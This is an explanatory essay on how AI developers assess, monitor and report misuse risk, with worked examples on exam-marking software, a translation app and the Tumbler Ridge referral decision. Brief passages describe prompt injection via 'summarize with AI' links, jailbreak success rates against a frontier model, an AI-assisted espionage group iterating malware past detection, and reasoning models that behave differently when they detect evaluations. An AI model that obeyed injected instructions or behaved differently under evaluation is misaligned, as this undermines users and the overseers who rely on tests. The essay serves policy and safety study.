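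A company can act responsibly without a threshold, and perhaps more strictly than a company that has one. But nobody outside Anthropic could have said in advance that those restrictions were called for, or could use its policy to object if the next chief executive lifted them. OpenAI's threshold at least gave outsiders a published definition to compare with the evidence on Astra. OpenAI has since announced that it will change its framework too.

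California law penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, but it doesn't set a common threshold for significant misuse potential. When a company revises its framework, it could apply the old wording to any model already in testing. This could reassure outsiders while leaving the company free to correct mistakes, and it would be little burden if the revision is honest.

### Misuse that no threshold covers

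All these thresholds concern catastrophes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the risks it tracks in this way to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Fraud is plausible and measurable, but it is not new, and banks can sometimes recover the money. Yet Anterola and colleagues calculate that about 73% of the added harm from a public release would come from phishing, email fraud, common malicious software and ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers warn that this share depends on how they divided up the $500 billion. If it is roughly right, most of the added harm comes from crimes that few people would call catastrophic.

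Sexual imagery made without consent can do irreparable harm to the person it shows, but no single case comes close to meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The thresholds also leave out accidental misuse, because they are about what a model would let an attacker do. Even a large number of patients trusting bad medical advice would not count.

Companies also address lesser harms outside their thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles requests to help with fraud more safely than its predecessor and applies age limits more consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers health and mental-health conversations in sections separate from the threshold tests. Anthropic covers lesser harms in its usage policy. But poor results in these areas do not trigger the commitments attached to a threshold, such as a pause in development.

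A model below every threshold can therefore still need a formal assessment because of how people will use it. The invented company's model for rebuilding patients' voices would never come close to any of these thresholds, even in its original design, which would have let a fraudster clone anybody's voice.

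## What does a formal misuse risk assessment contain?

A formal misuse risk assessment is a written argument that a system is safe enough to release, with the evidence attached. Assessors describe what the system is for and how people could misuse it, work out how each misuse would cause harm, and compare the estimated risk with a limit. They also record the safeguards, the risk that remains, who decided to go ahead, and what would lead them to reconsider the decision.

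CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, is a useful model. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights but not risks to the organisation, so lawsuits and bad publicity don't belong in the assessment. Companies often list both kinds of risk in one register, which can make harm to people outside the company look minor compared with damage to the share price.

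The standard is not final. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* lists the public consultation as closing at the end of July 2026, though Germany's consultation on the draft ran from 11 September to 11 November. A catalogue entry for the draft gives a publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the EU's rules for most high-risk uses take effect.

A standard can skip the final vote if its consultation goes well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Any comments are then held for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The risk management draft still lacks the legal presumption of conformity, which the companion standard on quality management gained when the EU's Official Journal cited it. The EU announced that citation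 on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

### Purpose, misuse and scenarios

The draft provides for a risk management plan and a risk management file. The file is all the records and other documents that risk management produces, a definition the draft takes from the medical-device standard. Under that older standard, the maker first writes a plan that sets out who is responsible, which risks are acceptable and how it will check its safeguards. A reader can then use the file to trace each hazard from the first analysis to the safeguard and its test, and to see whether any safeguard went untested.

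Suppose a company sells software that marks essays in school exams, and its instructions tell teachers to read every essay before confirming the mark. (The company and its numbers are invented.) The assessors should copy the intended purpose from the instructions and sales material rather than write a new one. If the company promises "marking without the reading" on its website, they need to know now, because teachers who skip the reading would be using the product as advertised.

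The assessment next lists the foreseeable misuses. Some teachers misuse the software accidentally because they believe it flags every essay that is difficult for it to mark, so they confirm the marks on unflagged essays without reading the essays. A pupil might also misuse it intentionally by ending an essay with an instruction to award full marks.

For each misuse, the assessors write a scenario. The draft distinguishes a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. Here the hazard is that the software undermarks essays in an unusual style. In the risk scenario, the software doesn't flag the essay, so a teacher trusts the mark and confirms it. The hazardous situation is a wrong mark in the pupil's official results, and the harm is a lost university place. Writing out these steps helps because the company can intervene at several of them, for instance by letting pupils appeal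 before the results become final.

The assessors then estimate the risk and give the evidence for each number. If the software marks 100,000 essays a year, teachers confirm 4% of the marks without reading the essay, and 2% of the software's marks are seriously wrong, then about 80 pupils a year get a seriously wrong mark on an essay no teacher has read. The 4% could come from records of how long each essay stayed on a teacher's screen, and the 2% from examiners re-marking a sample. The draft calls such data "objective evidence", a term that would not cover a product manager's confidence in the software.

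### Setting the limit before seeing the results

The company should have decided in its plan how many pupils would be too many, before it knew the figure was 80. Otherwise, having already spent the development budget, it may find reasons to accept 80.

CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is understandable because the standard has to cover exam marking, border control and credit scoring, and no single number would suit all of them. But the provider of an exam-marking system could set its limit at 100 affected pupils and follow every step correctly without making the system any safer.

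The draft has some checks on this. One clause covers the management policy for setting the criteria, one annex covers the evidence behind them, and another annex covers criteria for fundamental rights, where the number of people affected may be a poor measure of harm. A regulator could still object that a risk is unacceptable under the AI Act. A provider can make its limit more convincing by comparing it with existing practice, such as how often tired human examiners make equally serious mistakes.

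### Safeguards, tests and the remaining risk

Suppose the company set its limit at 10 affected pupils a year, so 80 is too many. The company changes the software to withhold its mark on the hardest fifth of essays until the teacher has entered one. If those essays contain 90% of the serious errors, the expected number of affected pupils falls to 8.

The company still has to test this estimate. If it runs the new version on 3,000 essays and finds no pupil harmed in this way, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but that could still mean up to 100 pupils a year. To show directly that the rate is below its limit of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 essays without a case. Testing the parts of the estimate separately takes less work. For example, the company can check how many of the serious errors fall in the hardest fifth. If the share is 85% rather than 90%,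 12 pupils are affected, which is above the limit of 10, and the software fails. An assessment that gives only the estimate of 8 would not show how close the result is to the limit.

An average is less useful in the case of the pupil who types an instruction, because a trick that works once will spread round the school. The assessors would instead record the red-teaming results from before and after the repair.

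The draft has one step for judging each residual risk and another for judging the overall residual risk. The second step is necessary because small risks add up. If the company had found 20 kinds of misuse that each affected 8 different pupils, each kind would be within the limit of 10, but 160 pupils would get wrong marks.

In a note on testing, the draft also treats the overall residual risk as something that must be acceptable under both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider that follows the standard would therefore find it hard to claim that it need not act on misuse.

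### The decision and what would reopen it

The managers who approve the release should sign and date the decision, and the document should record any serious disagreement. If somebody is harmed a year later, investigators can use this record to tell whether the managers knew about the risk and accepted it, never heard of it, or overruled the person who raised it.

The document should also state what would make its conclusion wrong. For the marking software, the conditions might be that teachers start confirming more than 5% of marks unread, that the company replaces the underlying model, or that a university starts using the marks for admissions. Specific conditions work better than a promise to review the assessment "as appropriate", because staff monitoring the product know what to look for and managers can't easily argue that nothing has changed.

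### How an impact assessment differs

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and society. An organisation that follows it describes the system, its data, the setting and the people it may affect, then considers benefits and harms. The standard covers system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and suggests defining sensitive and restricted uses in advance.

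The two standards overlap but suit different decisions. An impact assessment is better for deciding whether a school should have automated marking at all, because it includes effects such as teachers losing touch with their pupils' writing. The European draft is better for showing that a particular safeguard reduces a particular risk to an agreed level. A provider that completes only an impact assessment may list possible misuses without testing whether its safeguards prevent them.

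According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission has also published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers will have to complete, and is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027. These deployers must use the template once it is final, which should make their assessments easier to compare.

### Reports on frontier models

Developers of the most capable models write a different kind of document, called a Safety and Security Model Report. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, they send it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, by the time they release a model. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

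A Model Report must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable. Developers also set their own limits here, but the limits take a stricter form than in the draft standard. Developers define measurable levels of risk based on a model's abilities, including at least one level the model has not reached. They also leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or attackers get around its safeguards.

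The developer must then report every test result relevant to the risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples are useful because a reader can check whether answers the developer scored as harmless really are. The developer also compares the risk with and without safeguards, describes the safeguards' limitations, and attaches any available reports from outside testers. If it used no outside testers, it must explain why.

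The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. New tools, a change in how people use the model, or a serious incident can require an update. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the old one within a month.

Most of the risks that every developer must consider involve intentional misuse, but the chapter also lists "inappropriate use of the model" as a possible source of systemic risk. Its example is using a model for tasks that don't match its abilities, which is how much accidental misuse happens. A developer whose assessment covers only terrorists and hackers has therefore probably read the chapter too narrowly.

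Most of what the public sees comes from system cards, which companies publish when they release a model. These mainly describe the model, its test results and its safeguards, while a risk report, such as Anthropic's, makes an overall case about the danger. The formats differ so much that the documents are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that developers use different methods, baselines and formats for biological risk. It also finds that they pay less consistent attention to versions for trusted customers, which can have fewer safeguards. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold.

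| Document | What it covers | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Accidental misuse | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management file, draft prEN 18228 | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from one AI system | Provider | Included in foreseeable misuse | Provider, and authorities that ask |
| Impact assessment, ISO/IEC 42005 | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society | Organisation doing the assessment | Included in foreseeable misuse | Up to the organisation |
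| Model Report, EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks from one model or several related ones | Developer | Only where the harm could be systemic | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| System card | A model's abilities, test results and safeguards | Developer | Varies | Anyone |

### From evidence to a conclusion

OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra, the model it had designated Critical for hacking, is an example of such an argument. It has three main steps. First, Astra can carry out dangerous attacks, so unrestricted access would be too risky. Second, the model's refusals, separate classifiers, monitoring and limits on access make those attacks much harder. Third, the remaining risk is therefore low enough for a release.

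The first step is strong because Astra broke out of a well-protected browser, a result that a badly designed test can't explain. Evidence that a model lacks an ability is weaker, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

The second step needs more support. In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick Astra into helping with hacking, the model failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the tests may be harder or easier than what attackers do, but the refusal rate isn't enough by itself to justify the release.

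Preventing misuse therefore depends mostly on the other safeguards. The assessment needs to state how often a harmful request gets past both the refusals and the classifiers, and how many attempts a person can make before OpenAI closes the account. If the classifiers caught 95% of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, about 0.4% of all harmful requests would get through. But the two safeguards may miss the same cleverly worded requests, so OpenAI would have to test them together.

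The third step depends on how much risk is acceptable, which OpenAI's framework leaves to the company's judgement. An outsider could therefore accept all the evidence and still be unable to check the conclusion. A limit set beforehand, such as a maximum success rate for realistic attacks, would have made the argument much easier to assess.

### Who writes, owns and checks the document?

Usually, the people who build a system supply the facts and someone outside the project conducts the assessment. The builders know the system best, but they also want to release it, which gives them a reason to play down its dangers. A separate risk team has less reason to do so but may not understand the product.

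The European Commission's Code divides the work into four roles. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, including by conducting risk assessments. This executive must not also run research or product development. Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, check whether the process is adequate. A board committee or similar body oversees everything. Companies can divide the work differently, but those that use this arrangement are presumed to have met the Code's requirement.

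In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on these roles that focuses on how to allocate them, because that is where the Code most needs clarification. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. The Code also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without these resources, a chief risk officer may be unable to rerun a test and have to rely on the research team's account of it.

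*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies in December 2025, and their median score for risk governance was only 20%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and none had a central function coordinating all its AI risk management. A company may do more than its published framework describes, and the Commission could not yet enforce the Code's underlying duties. Even so, if a company has no internal auditor, its board may hear about a risk only from the people who created it.

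Outside auditors could help with this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent experts secure access to confidential information, including model internals, governance records and staff interviews. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the most that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

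Auditors also depend on their clients if the clients choose and pay them. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and it calls for urgent work on other ways of paying them. Several of its authors work at organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which would presumably gain influence or business if companies adopted the proposal. Independent auditing is still a sound idea, since few people would trust a bank that audited its own accounts.

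Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Accidental misuse has no category of its own. A doctor's reliance on a chatbot for a task it was never meant to do could fall under unintended system behaviour, but an auditor looking for faults in the system might find none.

### How much should the public see?

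Some details of an assessment are dangerous to publish. Attackers could reuse a list of the prompts that defeated a safeguard, and a precise account of where a model helps with work on a virus could save them months. Engineers may also describe a weakness more frankly if they don't expect their description to be published.

But secrecy also hides bad reasoning. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. According to Uuk, signatories of a November 2026 open letter to European leaders similarly argue that the EU's most demanding duties for AI developers rely on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as test results.

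Under the European Commission's Code, the AI Office gets the whole Model Report, apart from anything a national security law requires the developer to remove. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can remove details from the summary that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Protecting safeguards is a convincing reason to remove details, but commercial sensitivity is easier to abuse because it covers almost any unflattering test result.

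Similarly, Brundage and colleagues favour giving full audit reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and summaries to everyone else. They don't think publication alone can create trust, because much of the detail is legitimately confidential and requires expertise to interpret.

For intentional misuse, a developer could usually publish how often attacks succeeded without publishing the attacks. An attacker could still use OpenAI's refusal rates for Astra and its predecessor, for example, to decide which model to try first. But an attacker can learn the same thing by trying both for an afternoon, while a customer or journalist probably can't. If a developer removes something from the published assessment, it could mark the gap and have an auditor confirm that the missing part supports the conclusion.

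Companies have much less reason to keep findings about accidental misuse secret. If the exam company published the share of teachers who confirm marks without reviewing them, the figure would not help anyone cheat, and schools could use it to check their own staff. The company may fear embarrassment or a lawsuit, but its competitors' customers are probably making the same mistake.

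## What has to happen after the system is released?

An assessment goes out of date once people start using the system. Suppose a company sells an app that translates conversations for tourists. Its assessors may have considered the risk that the app mistranslates a diner's warning about a peanut allergy. But a nurse who found the app useful on holiday may start using it at work to explain drug doses to patients, which no test covered.

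People who misuse systems on purpose also adapt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used the company's Claude models to automate much of its hacking. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then kept rebuilding the malware until it escaped detection. Anthropic says persistent attackers also continuously test its own safeguards.

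The provider may later replace the underlying model or connect the system to new tools, and new features create new ways to misuse it. Microsoft describes attackers hiding instructions in the links behind "summarize with AI" buttons so that an AI system keeps favouring certain sources. An assessor could hardly have tested for this before such buttons existed.

Even the tests that assessors did run may not match how the model behaves with real users. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, and that they comply with harmful requests more often when a prompt seems hypothetical.

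### From a warning sign to a decision

After release, the developer first has to detect misuse. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company scans for misuse with classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Developers also get leads from outside. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* mentions intelligence partners and public sources, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp started an investigation of a Cambodian fraud network.

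Trained staff then review what the software has flagged. At OpenAI they look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern, or the reverse. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation.

If the user has broken the rules, the provider can send a warning, suspend the account or close it. OpenAI also tries to close the same person's other accounts and block new ones, and it lets people appeal. But the account holder may not be the culprit. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such a case, the provider should cancel the key and warn its owner.

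The provider also needs to correct the system, because banning people leaves the weakness they used in place. Microsoft has adjusted the filters in its Copilot assistants after studying reported cases. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and could end a chat with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person.

The provider may also need to tell people outside the company. A bank can stop a payment and a messaging service can close a fraudster's account there, but an AI company can't do either. Victims may have no other way of finding out that they were targeted. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the Russian group had targeted, and the group had set up some of its break-ins so that victims wouldn't notice.

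The last resort is to withdraw a feature, which is easier if the provider has planned for it. When Microsoft introduced an AI agent to answer customers' questions on its websites, it released the agent in stages and kept the ability to pause or reverse each change. A provider that releases a feature to everyone at once will find it harder to withdraw, because customers may already depend on it.

These steps need not happen in this order. If someone is in immediate danger, the provider should call the police first. If a feature is causing serious harm, the provider should switch it off while the review continues.

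### Signs of an honest mistake

Suppose a fraudster is also using the translation app. He translates the same declaration of love into nine languages from several accounts that share a payment card. When the app refuses, he rewords the request or opens another account. The nurse uses one account in her own name, during her shifts, and types drug names and doses openly. If the app told her it was unsuitable for medical instructions, she would probably stop.

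How people react to a refusal or warning is perhaps the most useful sign, because it shows what they do once they know the rules. Another sign is whether many unconnected people do the same thing. If nurses in 30 hospitals have independently started using the app for drug doses, the cause is probably the product or its advertising.

Neither sign is conclusive. Honest users also reword requests, often because the first answer was poor, and criminals can look respectable. One hacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. A reviewer who saw only the flaw reports would have taken him for a legitimate researcher.

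Honest mistakes call for a different response, because banning the nurse would not change how the other 29 hospitals use the app. The company could have the app show a warning whenever it recognises a drug name, or build and test a medical version.

Misuse that breaks no rules is harder to detect, because most monitoring software looks for broken rules. A provider has to look separately for repeated questions, complaints that share a misunderstanding, and heavy use for unsupported tasks. Microsoft's analysis of Copilot conversations, for instance, indicates that nearly one in five health conversations involve people assessing their own symptoms. Not all of that is necessarily misuse, and the figure doesn't show that anyone was harmed. A sensible next step would be to ask a sample of those users what they did with the answers.

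### What the companies' figures show

In 2025, Microsoft wrote playbooks on 13 topics for responding to AI incidents, which staff rehearse. Its Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions that year, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28% of reported cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as harm arising from AI. Many of the submissions apparently come from researchers looking for flaws, so they are a better guide to the system's weaknesses than to how many people misuse it. Monitoring can also be faulty, and Microsoft had to fix a problem with the logs that record Copilot interactions.

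Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Misuse may have grown less than the number of bans, because the total includes accounts of people who broke the terms of service or lived in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. The total would also rise if detection improved or if a few people opened thousands of accounts each.

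Banned users made 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals but less than 0.4% of bans. The true rate of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4%, because many people who lose an account unfairly won't appeal.

The figures for serious misuse are far smaller. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those for which it had enough detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted between February 2024 and October 2025. The two numbers aren't comparable because a network can be anything from a few people to a large criminal business.

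Anthropic's September 2026 report contains case studies that the company chose because they were notable or new. Only one involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That could mean the extra safeguards on those models work, but Fable was on sale for less than three months of the period covered, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected. The report's seven subjects, from scams to biological misuse, are all forms of deliberate misuse. None of these companies publishes a comparable count of honest mistakes.

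### Whether to tell the police about a user

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, for possible violent intentions. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. They considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The website Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI's standard at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company concluded that the account did not meet it.

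In February 2026, the woman killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI then contacted the police. After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

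O'Leary (2026), a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for AI, set out the company's response. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. OpenAI no longer requires a user to have revealed the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers a referral. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive its software should be. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria.

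OpenAI had apparently begun to relax its criteria some months before the shooting. If it had applied the relaxed criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have reported this one in time, though nobody knows whether the police could have prevented the attack. O'Leary's commitments do not include rechecking old cases. This seems worth adding, because the recheck could be limited to accounts that staff had already considered reporting.

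OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. In September, British Columbia announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California. The attorney general has complained that OpenAI would not give the province the attacker's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

The decision looks plainly wrong in hindsight, but a company has to apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Its software flags 90 of them, but it also flags one in a thousand of the other users, which is about 500,000 innocent people. If reviewers then report 72 of the 90 and one in a thousand of the innocent people flagged, the police get 572 names, and 500 of those belong to people who were never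 going to hurt anyone.

With a looser standard, the reviewers might recognise 85 of the 90 but report 1,000 innocent people. The company would find 13 more dangerous users but send the police to 500 more harmless ones. Many people would accept that trade-off to prevent a massacre, provided the police visits are careful and the dangerous users really are dangerous. Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI avoided referring too many people partly because an unexpected police visit can be distressing.

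OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing error rates.

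In a case that OpenAI cites as a success, a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after the company told the FBI about conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues that investigators received only what the farmer typed and not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, OpenAI should start including the replies, because a court can't properly judge a conversation without seeing both sides.

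Reporting child sexual abuse material takes less judgement than reporting violent conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports made in the first half of 2026 to the US centre that collects them. Anthropic made 15,079, about 84% of them from hash-matching. A match with a known image is strong evidence by itself, whereas a violent conversation could be a threat, fiction or a cry for help.

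### How much should a provider watch?

Monitoring exposes everyone's conversations to some scrutiny to find a few dangerous people. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and violent thoughts they don't intend to act on. Some would stop asking for help if they expected a stranger to read their messages, and those with something to hide could move to a service without monitoring.

OpenAI limits this intrusion by having software screen conversations first and by restricting what its reviewers can see. These measures are reasonable, but users can't verify them. An outside auditor could check a sample of the reviewed conversations, and the company could publish how often the police found that a referral had no basis, though the software would still scan every conversation.

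The conflict with privacy is much milder for honest mistakes. The translation company needs to know that many people are asking about drug doses, but it doesn't need their names. Microsoft removed identifying details and combined the data before analysing Copilot's health conversations. Small groups, such as the only clinic in a town, can still be recognisable, so a provider should also avoid reporting very small numbers.

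To ban someone for intentional misuse, a provider eventually has to connect the behaviour to a person. The case for doing so is strong when lives are at risk and weak for minor breaches of the terms of service. A provider can therefore require stronger evidence before a human reads a conversation about a lesser harm.

### Models that the provider cannot watch

All of this works only if requests pass through the provider's computers. When somebody downloads an open-weight model, it runs on their own machine, so the provider never sees the requests or the answers and has no account to close. If the provider finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. It could build in software that reports misuse, but people intent on misusing the model would remove that software.

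Other organizations can still do some monitoring. Many customers rent open-weight models from cloud companies, which could monitor their own computers for misuse. Banks, messaging services and the police may notice the results of misuse without knowing which model the culprit used. The developer can still learn about honest mistakes from surveys and public discussions, since confused users often ask for help.

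Providers that do control access have a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so each provider sees only part of it. For example, a fraudster could write his messages with one model and translate them with another, and each task might look harmless on its own.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore shouldn't count on monitoring when it estimates residual risk.

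### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some laws require providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The table compares the deadlines.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Longest time allowed | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems; in practice from 2 December 2027 at the earliest | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights | National authority |
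| EU Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53; since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
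| New York, RAISE Act; from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | The state |

New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes, but the two periods start at different moments. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident. (A summary by the California State Assembly incorrectly counts from the incident itself.) New York's begins when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that investigated for three weeks before reaching that conclusion could therefore report on the 24th day and still be on time in New York.

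New York's Department of Financial Services could close that gap, because the amended law gives it broad power to make rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an incident narrowly, as harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or a loss of control, or certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified, since it killed or injured fewer than 50 people and involved none of the listed kinds of incident. None of the four rules would have specified what OpenAI should do in June 2025 either, because an alarming conversation is not yet an incident.

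The European definitions are wider. If a hospital relied too heavily on a high-risk system and a patient died as a result, the provider would probably have to report it, even if the system had not malfunctioned.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the public will depend on a yearly report to legislators for information about them. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

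### What reopens an assessment

Five kinds of event should send a provider back to its assessment.

- **A new use.** It doesn't matter whether the provider planned it. Once nurses commonly use the translation app for drug doses, the company has to design against that use or adopt it as an intended purpose and test it.
- **A new release stage.** Fifty invited testers are unlikely to include a fraudster, but a million customers will. Microsoft tried its programming assistant with a few of its own teams and widened access after finding no significant risks.
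- **A substantial modification.** In California, a large developer's duty to summarise its risk assessments applies to a substantially modified frontier model as well as a new one. The developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. In the EU, a high-risk system generally needs a new conformity check after an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose.
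- **An incident.** Near misses count, and so do incidents at a competitor with a similar product.
- **A fixed interval.** California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Regular reviews pick up gradual changes, such as clerks checking a little less each month. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight is poorly suited to AI agents, so an agent that can spend money or delete files also needs continuous monitoring between reviews.

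The provider rarely has to repeat the whole assessment. If the translation company changes only the app's voice, it can keep its findings about fraud and check again whether patients mishear the numbers.

A provider may update a system every week without any single update seeming substantial, yet after a year the system can be very different from the one the assessors approved. Reviewers should therefore compare each update with the last version assessed, rather than with the previous week's version.

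## How well do these assessments foresee and prevent harm?

An assessment's successes are hard to see because a prevented harm leaves no incident to count. Failures are easier to study, since researchers can check whether the company involved had identified the risk before the harm occurred. They can also compare companies' safety policies with practice in industries such as aviation. Recent studies have done both, and both results are fairly unfavorable to AI companies.

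### What companies had told investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to identify the AI harms that companies had warned about. They collected 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 in which an AI system had led to harm, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed such systems. An AI model sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, and its classifications closely matched a human's on samples of both.

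For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the harm. In 950 of them, or half, the company did not name the type of risk involved either before or after. In 845, it named the risk both times. Companies added the risk after 99 incidents and dropped it after seven.

| Type of harm | Incidents where the company disclosed the risk neither before nor after |
|---|---|
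| System failures, including errors and attacks on the system | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 42% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 55–64% |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 97% |
| Damage to the information that society shares | 100% |

Companies mostly disclose harms that are likely to cost them money. Fraud is a partial exception, because most fraud incidents involved a user or an outsider misusing a system, for example to run scam adverts with fake videos on Facebook, and the victims bore most of the loss. Disclosure of over-reliance, which is close to accidental misuse, depends heavily on the product. Tesla had long warned investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclosed little about the risks of their chatbots.

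Companies had disclosed the risk in advance in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, but in 24% of those where they only deployed it. The gap is worrying for accidental misuse, because a deployer is often the only organisation that can see its staff relying too much on a system.

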